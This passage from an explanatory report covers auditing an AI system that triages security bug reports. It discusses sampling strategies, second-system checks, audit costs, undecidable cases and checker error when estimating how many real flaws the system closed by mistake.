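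The extra checks on badly written reports raise the chance of finding none of the four well-written real reports from about 20% to 48%. They also don't make the total number of misses easier to estimate, because real reports are equally rare in both groups of closed reports. Uneven sampling improves the estimate of the total only if it concentrates on reports that are more likely to have been closed by mistake.

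*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) describes a way to choose which cases to check. It divides cases into groups, then picks more of the cases in each group that the model's own scores suggest it got wrong. On images of handwritten digits, where the model was wrong 1% of the time, checking 100 cases this way was about as precise as checking 900 at random. On four other datasets, the reported gains were equivalent to checking 1.4 to 2.2 times as many cases. The method could help much less if a triage system is confident when it wrongly closes a badly written report.

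A company could also run a second triage system over its closed reports and check more of those that the second system would have accepted. Between them, the five approaches that Tsegai and colleagues tested caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, whereas the best single approach caught 134. All five missed the other 26, so the sample must also include reports that every system would close.

### Costs and uncertain answers

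At an hour per report, checking 300 closed reports takes one engineer seven or eight weeks. In the invented example, the check would find between two and three real flaws on average, or one for every 112 hours of work. Automatic reproduction, as at Elastic, takes far less of an engineer's time, but it can fail when a report's steps are incomplete, so it is better at confirming flaws than at ruling them out.

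Repeating a test with rewritten reports takes less work than repeating a random recheck, because the organisation can run the same versions again whenever it changes the model or the prompt, as long as it keeps them out of the system's training data and examples. The results of a random recheck apply only to the system that made those decisions, so the organisation needs a new sample after a major change.

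Checkers won't be able to decide whether some reports are real, even after a thorough check. Suppose they find two real reports in a simple random sample of 300 and can't decide about ten others. The estimated miss rate is 12% if none of the ten is real and 46% if all of them are. Undetermined cases are likely to be most common among incomplete reports, so leaving them out could hide much of the under-triage that the audit is meant to find. Publishing both figures shows how much remains unknown.

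Checkers also make mistakes, and these matter more when real reports are rare. If they wrongly judged 1% of false reports to be real, a sample of 300 would produce about three false misses, slightly more than the number of true ones. A second person should therefore recheck every apparent miss, along with some of the reports that the first checker rejected, since errors there would hide true misses. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* had another company's model relabel a sample of the items its AI had labeled, and one of the researchers settled each disagreement. That takes less work than a full second check, but it won't catch mistakes that both models make.
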